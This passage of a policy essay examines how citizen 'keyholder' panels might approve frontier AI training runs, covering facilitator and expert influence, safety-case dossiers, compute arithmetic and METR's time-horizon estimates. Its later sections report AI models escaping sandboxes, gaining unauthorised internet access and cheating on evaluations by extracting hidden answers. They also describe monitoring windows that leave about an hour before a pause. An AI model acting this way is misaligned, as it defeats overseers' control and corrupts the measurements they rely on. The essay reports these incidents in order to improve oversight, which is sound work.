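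Lang concludes that the members made an authentic decision. They were free from outside pressure and had time to reframe the issue and develop their own criteria from their experience as voters. Given the result, they probably weren't following the prevailing expert opinion. But the expert panels didn't brief them and, as in Cambridge, the outcome alone can't show whether the members deferred to the people who did.

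Lang also noticed staff building up the members' confidence. From the first selection meetings, they treated the citizens as very important people and told them they were part of something historic. In Lang's account, this gave members a sense of moral authority to take part in a political decision, on top of their legal authority. The same could matter for keyholders, because somebody who feels like a guest among experts will probably find it harder to refuse a training run than somebody who believes the decision is rightly theirs.

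### How much a facilitator can sway a group

Jack Blaney, who chaired the British Columbia assembly, ran it without formal rules of debate because, he said, "you can be a slave to them, and to those who know them well." This left him to judge what was reasonable and when the members had reached a consensus. Lang thought he was a particularly skilled listener, and most of the members she interviewed were generally comfortable with his decisions, but a less able or less fair chair would have had the same freedom.

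It is hard to tell from observation alone how much a facilitator changes a group's decision, because groups with forceful facilitators may also have different kinds of members. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which groups get which kind of moderator. Paolo Spada and James Vreeland did this in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), which tested moderators who depart from neutrality. Their results suggest that such moderators can deliberately shift participants' views, but the experiment did not measure how often facilitators do this or how much trained ones steer a group without meaning to.

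Doing without a facilitator is also risky, because the most confident people may take over. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had 94 small groups discuss how to distribute money, and varied the number of women in each group and the decision rule. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke much less than an equal share of the time. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously, and when a group with many women decided by majority vote.

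The signature threshold might affect who speaks as well as who wins. If five of nine members must sign and five are already willing, they have no practical need to hear the other four, but under a unanimity rule they would need everyone's signature, including those of members who have not spoken. A facilitator can partly make up for a low threshold by asking quiet members what they think before anyone counts signatures.

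Panels with trained moderators seem to avoid the worst of this. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues studied 21 Deliberative Polls, in which random samples of citizens discuss an issue in moderated small groups and answer the same survey before and after. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, they found no routine or strong tendency for opinions to move towards those of the socially advantaged members. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, invented the Deliberative Poll, so he had an interest in the result. The study had no unmoderated groups for comparison, so the result may not be entirely due to the moderators.

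Facilitators also set the tone, which is harder to measure. *Who holds the power* (2024), a briefing from CAST, a British research centre on climate and society, argues that people arrive at an assembly with learned expectations about what taking part means, including how rational or emotional they should be. A facilitator who always asks for a reason, and then for evidence, will reinforce those expectations. This may be useful when the panel is discussing a forecast of a model's abilities, but it is less suitable when a keyholder is trying to say that a risk is intolerable, because no test result could establish that.

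A biased facilitator matters more for keyholders because their panel is small. In an assembly of a hundred people, each facilitator sits with one table, so a biased one might affect a tenth of the members. Nine keyholders would sit at one table, where a biased facilitator would reach all of them. The secretariat could first have the keyholders talk in groups of three, each with a different facilitator, and then compare the groups' conclusions. If keyholders were assigned to groups at random and one facilitator's groups kept favouring approval over many dossiers, that would be fairly good evidence that the facilitator was steering them.

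### Who writes the text

After the discussion, someone has to turn what people said into proposals the panel can vote on. In the Irish model, the chair and the secretariat review summary reports of the sessions and draft recommendations from them. The members then discuss, refine and vote on the drafts. By then, a member's remark has gone through a note-taker, a summary and a draft, and may have lost something at each step. Members can restore what was lost only if they remember it and notice that it is missing.

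The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had ten weekends and a budget of €5.4 million, compared with £560,000 for its British counterpart. President Macron initiated it, but its members had a good deal of freedom to develop their own ideas. Organisers and legal experts worked with them on their proposals. Citizens need this kind of help, because few of them can draft a law, and a government may find it easy to dismiss a proposal that conflicts with existing law. But anyone who tells them that a measure is legally impossible, or suggests a version that would be possible, also shapes what they ask for.

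The panel made bold proposals, including a ban on domestic flights where a train could replace them and, as Pfeffer notes, a constitutional change to make ecocide a crime. So experts can help with drafting without making a panel's proposals timid, at least when members have had time to work out what they want. CAST reports that participants also supported alternatives to an economy built around growth, but that Macron dismissed degrowth.

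The secretariat's drafting power would lie mostly in how it words the conditions attached to an approval. If several keyholders worry that a model might learn to help with cyberattacks, the secretariat could write that the developer "will monitor" this ability during training, or that the developer must stop the run if the model passes a particular test and may restart it only with five new signatures. A tired panel might accept either version because both respond to the worry, but the first would let the developer continue training even as the ability grew.

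A long list of conditions can also obscure the most important one. Climate Assembly UK produced 50 recommendations, and Elstub and colleagues argue that so many make it harder to hold a government to account for its response. Organisers of a German assembly on nutrition limited it to nine proposals so that members had to set priorities, and its report also included statements from dissenting minorities. Both practices would suit a keyholder panel. If four members refused to sign, they could explain why in their own words, and the secretariat would have no say over the text.

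### Who appoints the staff

If staff have these powers, it matters who chooses them. In Ireland, the Prime Minister appoints the Chair and Secretary of each citizens' assembly, and civil servants run it. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians*, finds this hard to reconcile with an OECD guideline that a team at arm's length from the commissioning public authority should run the process. Saintraint thinks the Irish arrangement helps win political support and trust from the start but may keep out more radical perspectives.

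Civil servants who had worked on the assemblies disagreed when Saintraint and the political scientist Jane Suiter interviewed them. They said the state already entrusts them with its core institutions, so entrusting them with an assembly shouldn't be controversial. Saintraint adds that Ireland has no specialist organisers, that hiring British ones would be politically sensitive, and that paying outside companies could leave the state without the skills to do the work itself.

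The former chair's account partly supports the civil servants. The chair describes the commissioning body as stepping back from all decisions once the assembly begins, which lets members work without influence from any government department. The assembly streamed its sessions live, and the organisers changed the programme in response to members' feedback. They held a session on the rights of nature only because members asked for it. But the chair was the sole judge of proceedings, would have had a casting vote, and had no formal job description beyond the assembly's terms of reference. The chair also acknowledges that the role carries a lot of power. A prime minister who stayed out of the meetings could still have influenced them by appointing a chair who was unlikely to cause trouble.

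Hiring outside organisers would not necessarily be safer. Curato's post *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies* summarises a study she wrote with Lucy Parry, based on 62 interviews with people involved in mini-publics. (The post is on a website of the EU's Joint Research Centre, but the views are her own.) Some interviewees had felt compelled to accept projects with too little time or with outcomes settled in advance, because refusing could have endangered their organisation's finances. The study also reported that some commissioning authorities tried to restrict the choice of experts and information, and that decisions about agendas, experts and the drafting of reports are often opaque. We can't tell from the interviews how common these problems are, but the interviewees had little reason to invent them.

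Civil servants may hesitate to displease the government that employs them, and contractors may hesitate to displease a client who might hire them again. Either could be a serious problem for keyholders. A government would have a strong interest in their decision if it hoped to use the new model in its own ministries or feared that a rival country would train one first. The civil servants' argument is more convincing when the state has no particular stake in the outcome.

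British Columbia's all-party committee is a partial remedy because a governing party that needs its opponents' consent will find it harder to install a friend. It would help less if all the parties wanted the run to go ahead. One member of that assembly also thought it helped to have a chair the government trusted, because this may have made ministers more willing to leave the process alone. Total distance from the government may therefore not be best if it makes the government nervous enough to interfere. Alternatively, the keyholders could choose their own staff.

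### When the same staff stay for years

Most assemblies disband within a year. A keyholder panel would need a standing secretariat, whose staff might easily stay for ten years while the citizens changed every two. The staff would then be the only people who remembered how the panel had dealt with earlier runs. If a new keyholder doubted a kind of safety test, an official could truthfully reply that the panel had accepted it six times before. The keyholder would then find it hard to object, even if the panel had accepted the test each time on that same official's advice.

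Ireland has used roughly the same model for a constitutional convention and then five assemblies in a row, although the staff have partly changed. Saintraint finds that the process has mostly improved. Successive chairs and secretaries persuaded the government to pay members, to tighten the lottery and, for questions that didn't involve the constitution, to draw members from all residents instead of only citizens. But some scholars complain that relying on civil servants stifles innovation. Saintraint also warns that experience can be lost when officials move to other posts, so replacing the whole secretariat every few years would carry the same risk.

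A standing secretariat would also deal repeatedly with the same few developers and depend on them for files, explanations and corrections, probably at short notice. A developer could influence officials without bribes or threats, by being more helpful to those who had been easy to work with. After some years, an official might regard a missing test as a normal delay, while a newcomer would see it as a reason to stop. The Irish cases offer little guidance here, because the staff of an assembly on biodiversity do not need the continuing cooperation of a single applicant.

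Keyholders who served longer than assembly members would have one advantage, because they could learn enough to question the agenda. Elstub and colleagues recommend that the commissioning authority set an assembly's broad subject, and that members choose their own priorities within it after receiving some initial information. They think Climate Assembly UK's members could have done this after the first weekend. They admit that members might fail to narrow the subject, or might spend too much time trying.

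The risk seems smaller for a panel that sees one dossier after another. By the third or fourth, the keyholders would know which chapters had left them with unanswered questions, and they could tell the secretariat to start with those next time. In Irish assemblies, an elected steering group of members discusses such choices with the chair, which saves time but gives those members more influence than the others. Nine keyholders could review the draft agenda together. This might take an hour for each run, and they would need to do it before the staff had written the summary.

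## How far expert witnesses move citizens' conclusions

Once the secretariat has chosen the witnesses, they might sway the keyholders a great deal or hardly at all. An expert on engineered viruses who speaks for an hour might get keyholders to spend the afternoon discussing viruses, raise their estimate of the danger, or persuade someone who was willing to sign to refuse. Each of these effects can occur without the others. Keyholders could discuss viruses all afternoon because they doubted her, or believe everything she said and still sign because the developer's precautions satisfied them.

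Most studies have measured only one effect of expert witnesses, whether on what a panel discusses, what its members believe, or what they recommend. Nearly all of these studies covered assemblies that advised on subjects such as climate, tax, abortion or the pandemic. Witnesses there did much the same job as they would for keyholders, so the studies are a fairly good guide to how keyholders would react to a speaker. They are a weaker guide to how much keyholders would depend on one, because assembly members could compare what they heard with the newspapers and their own lives.

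### When influence becomes undue

The broadest evidence comes from a systematic review of 92 empirical studies, which Newig summarises in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, an abstract for a political science conference. He reports substantial evidence that experts influence both what citizens say to each other and what they recommend. In his view, whether this influence is undue depends on how organisers design the panel and on the politics around it.

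He lists several ways experts exert influence. They frame the issue, for instance by treating a training run as a matter of national security rather than jobs. Members defer to their authority, or cannot check their claims because the experts know so much more. Experts can also affect the agenda, and facilitators can strengthen or weaken an expert's message when they pass it on.

According to Newig, these effects are especially strong when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the choice of experts is opaque or narrow. Keyholders would have a few days to study a dossier on a subject about as technical as any that citizens' panels have faced. Confidentiality would tend to make the choice of experts opaque, though it need not be. A secretariat might be unable to publish what a witness said or, if the run was secret, even that she had appeared.

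Newig also finds that citizens consistently reinterpret what experts tell them and reach their own judgements when they have plenty of time, competing experts, neutral facilitators and protection for their autonomy. A keyholder scheme could provide competing experts and neutral facilitators, and more time if developers accepted the delay, but it could not make the subject less technical.

From a review like this, we can learn which conditions tend to accompany undue influence, but not how much each one contributes. Organisers in a hurry probably also search less widely for speakers, so the effects of haste and narrow selection are hard to separate.

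### What witnesses get a panel to talk about

The most exact measurements come from the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, which put recordings of its public sessions online. Its 99 members mainly considered abortion, the ageing population, climate change and how Ireland holds referendums. Several experts spoke, usually on both sides of a question. Members then met in small private groups to discuss what they had heard, and each group drew up questions for a public session with the experts.

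Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023), in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, used YouTube's automatic captions to collect over 380,000 words from 64 expert presentations, 24 question sessions and 19 other items, such as opening addresses and votes. They checked about 34,000 of the words and found that only 0.7% were wrong. They then ran a separate topic model for each of the four main issues. Topic models find groups of words that tend to occur together and estimate how much of each text belongs to each group. The researchers chose between seven and ten topics per issue, which for climate included energy and farming.

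For each presentation, the researchers recorded the share of words the expert gave to each topic, then looked for question sessions among the next five items on the programme. If they found more than one, they used the session in which the topic took up the largest share. They also allowed for text length and the number of items in between. When an expert spoke almost entirely on one topic, that topic's predicted share of the question session was about 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.7). Topics from opening addresses and voting procedures didn't carry over in this way. The conclusion was the same when the researchers used the average share instead of the largest, or left out any one of the four issues.

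Müller and colleagues conclude that experts structure the discussion without dominating it. An overlap of half a session is large, but part of it has explanations other than the experts' influence. Members were there to question the experts, so it makes sense that they asked a pensions expert about pensions. Some sessions took questions only on specific topics. The transcripts also include the experts' answers, so some of the words about pensions would have come from the pensions expert.

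Nobody recorded the private group discussions, so the researchers used the question sessions as a stand-in. To check this choice, they coded the answers in four of the sessions and found that 63 of 69 directly addressed the question. The sessions therefore probably covered what members wanted to ask about. But these figures don't measure what members thought of the answers, because they would be much the same whether a group spent half an hour criticizing an expert's forecast or agreeing with it.

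The main risk for keyholders would be that a witness's topic took time away from other topics. If they spent half of a 90-minute session on whatever the last speaker had emphasised, they would have 45 minutes for everything else in a 600-page file, including dangers that no witness had raised.

The study's results on gender are harder to explain as ordinary learning. Müller and colleagues compared how much of each presentation covered the expert's main topic with how much of the later questions did. Relative to the presentation, the topic's share of the questions was about 22 percentage points lower for female experts than for male ones. Reactions to women were also weaker by a second method. Academics seemed to have less influence than other speakers by the first method, but the second gave no clear result.

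The study covered only 64 presentations, six of them by female academics, which is too few to show what caused the gap. But a speaker's gender has no bearing on whether her warning is true, so keyholders who paid less attention to women would sometimes neglect the better-informed witness. A secretariat could partly prevent this by giving every witness equal time for questions.

### What members come to believe

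A change of opinion is closer to a decision than a change of subject is. *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a Scottish Government report by government researchers and academics, describes an assembly that had a very broad remit and moved online during the pandemic. In a survey at the end, members rated how much they had changed their minds on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.23. They said the expert presentations had influenced them most, with other members and small-group work only slightly behind, and a panel of politicians had influenced them least.

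Observers in the room thought that members learned at least as much from each other as from the speakers. Sometimes members understood an expert's point only after another member had put it into everyday language. This is a hopeful sign for keyholders, but a mistaken expert could also gain credibility if a trusted colleague repeated the mistake.

People can be wrong about what changed their minds, so a weekend the assembly spent on tax is more informative. Members answered the same question at the start and end of the weekend, and their opinions changed drastically, with fewer undecided and a general shift in favour of higher taxes. They also answered four factual questions on subjects such as the Scottish budget and tax powers. Most members got each question wrong beforehand. More answered correctly afterwards, but more than half did so on only one question.

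So members had changed their opinions a great deal, even though most still got most of the facts wrong. We would expect this if they had taken the speakers' conclusions on trust. But an argument about fairness that didn't depend on those facts, or other members' stories of debt and lost jobs, could also have persuaded them.

The speakers may have leaned one way. A member of the group overseeing the assembly feared that the assembly had heard too narrow a range of ideas, and some observers questioned whether it had heard enough from conservatives and supporters of free markets. The overseers had not felt able to vet the evidence or identify speakers as experts would, and the organisers had little time to recruit anyone. A panel can therefore hear mostly one side even if nobody planned it.

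Members who thought the process was fair and felt influential were more likely to report large changes of opinion. A fair atmosphere may make people more open to persuasion, in which case a one-sided briefing would be especially effective in a panel that seemed well run. Or members who found the evidence convincing may have judged the process more kindly.

An experiment in Finland tested more directly whether the choice and order of experts matter. Over a weekend in March 2021, 70 people met online to discuss Covid-19 restrictions. Half questioned a law professor and a sociologist on Saturday and two health specialists on Sunday, while the other half questioned the same experts in the opposite order. The law professor and the sociologist stressed basic rights and the inequalities that the restrictions had made worse. The health specialists worried more about people ignoring the rules. If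 the first experts to speak determine how people approach the issue, the two groups should have ended up with different opinions.

On a 50-point scale of support for restrictions, the two groups' changes differed by less than a point on each day, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the group that heard the health specialists first clearly moved towards preferring firm restrictions to recommendations after questioning them. It moved back after hearing the law professor and the sociologist.

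That group might have given a different answer if it had voted on Saturday night. Keyholders would be in the same position if they ran out of time after hearing from the developer's engineers but before hearing from a critic.

The Finnish panel also had several advantages that keyholders would lack. Its members had lived with the pandemic for a year, and 64% of them were highly educated, compared with 23% of the population. The organisers used no lectures or briefing papers. Members wrote the questions in small groups, and the experts answered without having seen them, which probably made it harder to steer the discussion. The experiment was also so small that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both groups rated the experts' answers more highly on Sunday, whichever experts they were hearing, possibly because they had become better at asking questions. This may be the most encouraging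 result for keyholders, who would serve for a year or two.

Studies disagree on whether people change their minds while listening to experts or while talking to each other afterwards. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer surveyed an Australian citizens' jury at the start, after the information stage and after the discussion, and found that the significant change came during the information stage. In *Does Talking Matter?* (2020), Eoin O'Malley, David Farrell and Jane Suiter found the opposite. Keyholders who make up their minds during the briefing will tend to share its mistakes, but if they decide during discussion, they may hear something it left out.

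### Which proposals reach the ballot

The Irish assembly heard from 21 people on climate change. Fifteen were experts, and six spoke from personal experience, including one who had got colleagues to recycle and save energy at work. The members made 13 recommendations. *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings* (Muradova, Walker and Colli, 2020) traced these back to the speakers. The researchers watched every presentation twice, listed each speaker's proposals, and scored each proposal from 0 if missing from the ballot paper to 3 if it appeared almost exactly as the speaker had put it. They also scored how well the speakers communicated, using a handbook for climate scientists that recommends confidence, concrete examples and human stories.

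Because twenty-one speakers are too few for an ordinary statistical analysis, the researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that the successful cases share. Good communicators did well when they also made many proposals or when other speakers repeated their proposals, but communicating well was not enough by itself. Those who spoke from personal experience did better with a few proposals on a simple theme. One of them spoke only about food waste, which nobody else mentioned, and got two of four proposals onto the ballot.

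Some members preferred practical people to academics. One wrote, "Lock the scientists away and get the practitioners to the forefront." A developer's engineers might benefit from the same preference, because they build models and many of their critics only study them.

In this research, repetition mattered only in combination with other features, although Müller and colleagues cite it as finding that proposals were more likely to succeed when several experts repeated them. Muradova and colleagues suggest that repetition may make an idea easier to remember or more credible. But the most repeated ideas, such as wind energy and electric vehicles, may already have been prominent in Irish debates, which would explain both why speakers repeated them and why members adopted them. The researchers also accept that effective communicators may have had better arguments. The combinations of features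 fitted the cases only moderately well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.78 on a measure for which the accepted minimum is 0.75.

If repetition does persuade people, keyholders could easily make the mistake Goldman warns about and give too much weight to experts who merely repeat each other. For example, four witnesses might vouch for a safety test that they all learned about from the developer's report. The secretariat could guard against this by asking each witness what they had examined themselves.

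The Irish members didn't adopt everything the experts proposed. Five of one expert's nine proposals reached the ballot, as did five of another's seven. But citizens who choose among experts' proposals still depend on the experts to make good ones.

A comparison of the Irish sessions with a Dutch exercise found that experts had this kind of power in both countries. In the Dutch exercise, more than 10,000 people compared climate policies online, using experts' information about what each policy would do. In both cases, experts supplied facts and also had a significant part in designing the process and formulating the recommendations. A live assembly can add to their authority by giving them a privileged place in the room. In the online exercise, participants could easily overlook the choices experts had made in building the tool, because it presented their work as plain fact.

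A dossier could hide experts' judgements in the same way. A table that puts the chance of a serious accident at 0.1% depends on someone's decisions about which accidents count as serious and which to leave out, even though it looks neutral. The researchers who made the comparison concluded that a subject as technical as climate policy naturally gives experts a strong role, and that this role steers the results. They suggested, much as Xiyue and Christiano do, that citizens might guide policymakers better by concentrating on values.

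### Who gets to be a witness

The swing in the Finnish group suggests that a panel's conclusions could depend on whom it hears. A computer simulation seems to suggest the opposite. *Beyond the Echo Chamber* (Barrett, Gal and colleagues, 2025) models assembly members as software agents that change their opinions as they listen to experts and talk in small groups. The researchers fitted the model to the Scottish survey data and then varied the experts. The results changed little whether they chose the experts at random, gave them extreme views, or alternated between opposite extremes.

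Barrett and colleagues' robust results are less reassuring than they sound. They call the results robust because the simulated assembly kept meeting four criteria: its members moved closer to the experts, kept some variety of opinion, converged, and abandoned extreme views. They had chosen these criteria in advance as marks of a realistic model, so the movement towards experts was a requirement rather than a finding. A panel that drifted towards whichever experts it heard would always meet that requirement.

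Outsiders can rarely find out how real assemblies choose their experts. *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, by Roberts and five co-authors, notes that organisers consistently publish the demographic make-up of the citizens but not of the experts, even when there are about as many experts as citizens. Organisers also give no detailed account of how they found the experts. Roberts and colleagues want them to set diversity targets, publish anonymous data on the experts who took part, and report what kept others from taking part. They expect this mainly to help witnesses represent more of the public's interests and to make the result easier for the public to accept.

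Both would be worth having, but witnesses from every background could still all have learned about a run from the developer. Publishing who had employed or funded each witness, and what evidence each had seen first-hand, would be at least as useful. Even a confidential scheme could probably do this, because a list of employers reveals little about a model.

Well-chosen witnesses also have to make themselves understood. In Scotland, some presentations were too technical at first. One facilitator described sitting beside a member to explain what the speaker was saying, and seeing that the member was overwhelmed. The question sessions helped, because speakers could go back over basics they had assumed everyone knew. But 30% of the speakers did not feel fully briefed on what the organisers wanted from them.

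*Scientific Expertise in Citizen Assemblies*, a related review by Newig, mentions "epistemic brokers", who mediate between scientists and lay members. A broker could ask simple questions that keyholders are embarrassed to ask, or explain why two experts give different figures for the same risk. The keyholders would then have to trust the broker's account as well as the experts' accounts.

### When citizens go against the experts

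Citizens sometimes depart from expert evidence because they have forgotten it, which reduces the experts' influence but doesn't help catch their mistakes. Because of the pandemic, members of the Scottish assembly wrote their recommendations long after hearing much of the evidence. Facilitators found that members struggled to remember what earlier speakers had said, and some recommendations in the final report were not based on the evidence the assembly had heard.

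Carbon taxes provide a better example. Many economists recommend them as a cheap way to cut emissions. The Irish assembly supported higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, but the French climate convention left a carbon tax out of its proposals. France had recently been through the "yellow vest" protests, which began over fuel taxes, so the members had seen for themselves who felt the burden and could weigh the economists' advice against that.

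The clearest rejection came from South Australia, where a royal commission recommended in 2016 that the state pursue a plan to store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. The commission expected the plan to bring in a great deal of money. The state government then put the question to a citizens' jury of more than 300 people, and two-thirds opposed the plan under any circumstances. Jurors doubted the assumptions behind the economic forecast, objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented, and did not trust the government to manage the project.

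The outcome shows that citizens don't always approve a plan that an official inquiry has endorsed. As in Cambridge and British Columbia, though, the outcome alone doesn't prove independent judgement, since some jurors may have deferred to the plan's critics instead of the commission.

Some of what helped the jurors refuse would also help keyholders. The jurors' refusal left things as they were, and a keyholders' refusal would too, because the training run would not start. Two of the jurors' objections, about consent and trust, required no technical knowledge, and keyholders could object to a developer that had broken earlier promises. The jurors' economic objection would be much harder to reproduce. The commission had published its report, so economists outside the government could dispute the forecast in public, whereas the keyholders' dossier would be confidential.

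## Technical evidence that only the AI developer can supply

Members of a climate assembly depend on experts, but the experts' measurements come from hundreds of universities and weather services, so a speaker who misstates them risks a public correction. For a training run, the developer seeking approval holds almost all the evidence, including what data it has collected, how its last model behaved during training and how often its safeguards failed. Publishing some of this would help rivals or attackers, so even an honest developer has good reason to keep it secret, and a dishonest one can use the same reason as an excuse.

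Keyholders would also decide unusually early, before the new model exists. A drug regulator examines trial results, but even the AI developer can only forecast what a model will be like before training it.

Tests of an existing model can also miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. It was told to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it ran in, and posted them on a public website. During internal use, OpenAI had seen unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured, and it paused access to the model. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do. A developer can therefore mislead keyholders even if it tells them everything it knows.

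### What the dossier could contain

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which could serve as a dossier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

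In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, an existing model attempts tasks, and the scores it receives shape its later behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that make aviation's rigour hard to match.

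The technical part of such a file would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should search the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. They should attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them. If a serious alert goes unanswered, the run should pause automatically.

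卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines also require a colleague from outside the training team to look for any holes in the safety case and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI would thus need approval from all of these leaders, which is the strictest possible signature threshold.

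Keyholders should read the dissent report first, because its author's job was to find fault. But the author also works for the developer and may hope for a promotion there. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. For pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, a dossier could include only tests of other models.

A fuller dossier would have at least six parts, and outsiders could check some of them much better than others.

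| Part of the dossier | Who besides the developer could check it | What nobody could confirm before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The data centre's operator, from its chips and electricity use | Whether the developer will later ask for more |
| Training data | Auditors who sample the files | What the model will learn from them |
| Training method | Engineers who can read the code and repeat it on a small scale | Whether it works the same way at full scale |
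| Predicted capabilities | Evaluators who test earlier models | Whether the new model will follow the trend |
| Security | Specialists who try to break in, or out | Whether the new model will find a hole they missed |
| Stopping rules | Auditors who set off a test alarm | Whether managers will obey a real one when stopping is expensive |

Computing power is the easiest part to check because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a developer plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10^15 calculations a second, and in practice a run achieves about 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would perform

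100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 calculations.

If the dossier gives a figure of 10^26, either the chips will be idle for two-thirds of the time or someone has made a mistake. A keyholder could notice this with a calculator, provided the data centre's operator confirms the number of chips. But the keyholder would learn little from this about what the model will be able to do.

Stopping rules are also easier for laypeople to follow than most of the file. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another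 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore misbehave for about an hour before anyone stopped it. Keyholders could ask what the model might do in that hour without knowing how the monitors work.

They should also ask what happened after the developer last made similar promises. OpenAI said in August that it had tightened its security. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this doesn't shorten the time people need to decide to give the order.

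OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No law seems to require a safety case for a training run that hasn't started. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's risk assessments under Californian and European law cover models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. A keyholder scheme would need its own rules on what a dossier must contain, or the developer would decide.

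### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Developers can forecast some results of training well. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. But it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast, and keyholders would mostly care about particular abilities, such as whether a model can design a virus.

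The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity. A model reads a text one word (or fragment of a word) at a time and gives a probability for what comes next. If it gave the *N* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*N*, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

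OpenAI's leaders have proposed using perplexity, together with other tests, to set common limits on how capable AI systems may become, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company whose model was about to cross a limit would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Such a limit would suit keyholders because a developer could forecast a model's perplexity before a run. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI published its own models' figures but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

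Keyholders could rely less on forecasts if they approved a run in stages. They might sign for the first fifth, have evaluators test the partly trained model, and then decide whether to sign for the rest. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. But an early test would miss abilities that appear late in training, and keyholders would find it harder to refuse the second signature because the developer would already have spent a lot of money.

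### One evaluation with three answers

Even when an existing model has been carefully measured, the person summarising the results may have to make a choice that decides the case. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a set of software tasks.

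Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

Suppose OpenAI wanted to train Sol further, and a rule required keyholders to refuse any run that starts from a model with a horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under the 24-hour rule |
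|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The run may start |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Refuse |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Refuse |

A secretariat that put only one of these figures in its 20-page summary would in effect make the decision for the keyholders without writing anything false. It could defend any of the three. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, which makes sense because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown it can do the work. But a keyholder worried about cyberattacks might think stealing the answer is the skill that matters. Discarding the attempts can be defended as neutral, but it left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

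The choice of comparison also matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Keyholders would form very different impressions of the same test depending on whether they were told the model was about as capable as an existing one or able to do seven weeks of a programmer's work.

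METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest estimate has an interval that extends past 24 hours, so it doesn't establish that Sol is below the limit. METR still judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which came from OpenAI. A keyholder who disregarded the three figures and trusted METR's overall judgement would therefore still rely partly on the developer.

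The framing would not always matter this much. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a summariser could have picked any figure in that range without coming near the limit. The summariser has more influence when a measurement becomes unreliable or falls close to the limit, which is also when a panel is most useful.

A good summary of the Sol evaluation would give all three figures and METR's warning. The rule should also specify what happens when nobody can measure an ability reliably. The run waits if the developer has to show that the model is below 24 hours, but starts if opponents have to show that it is above. Lay keyholders can choose between these options as well as anyone, because the choice depends on which mistake they would rather risk.

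### What outside evaluators can see

METR's report also shows that an outsider can work honestly without being independent. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the staff checked only for confidential material and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

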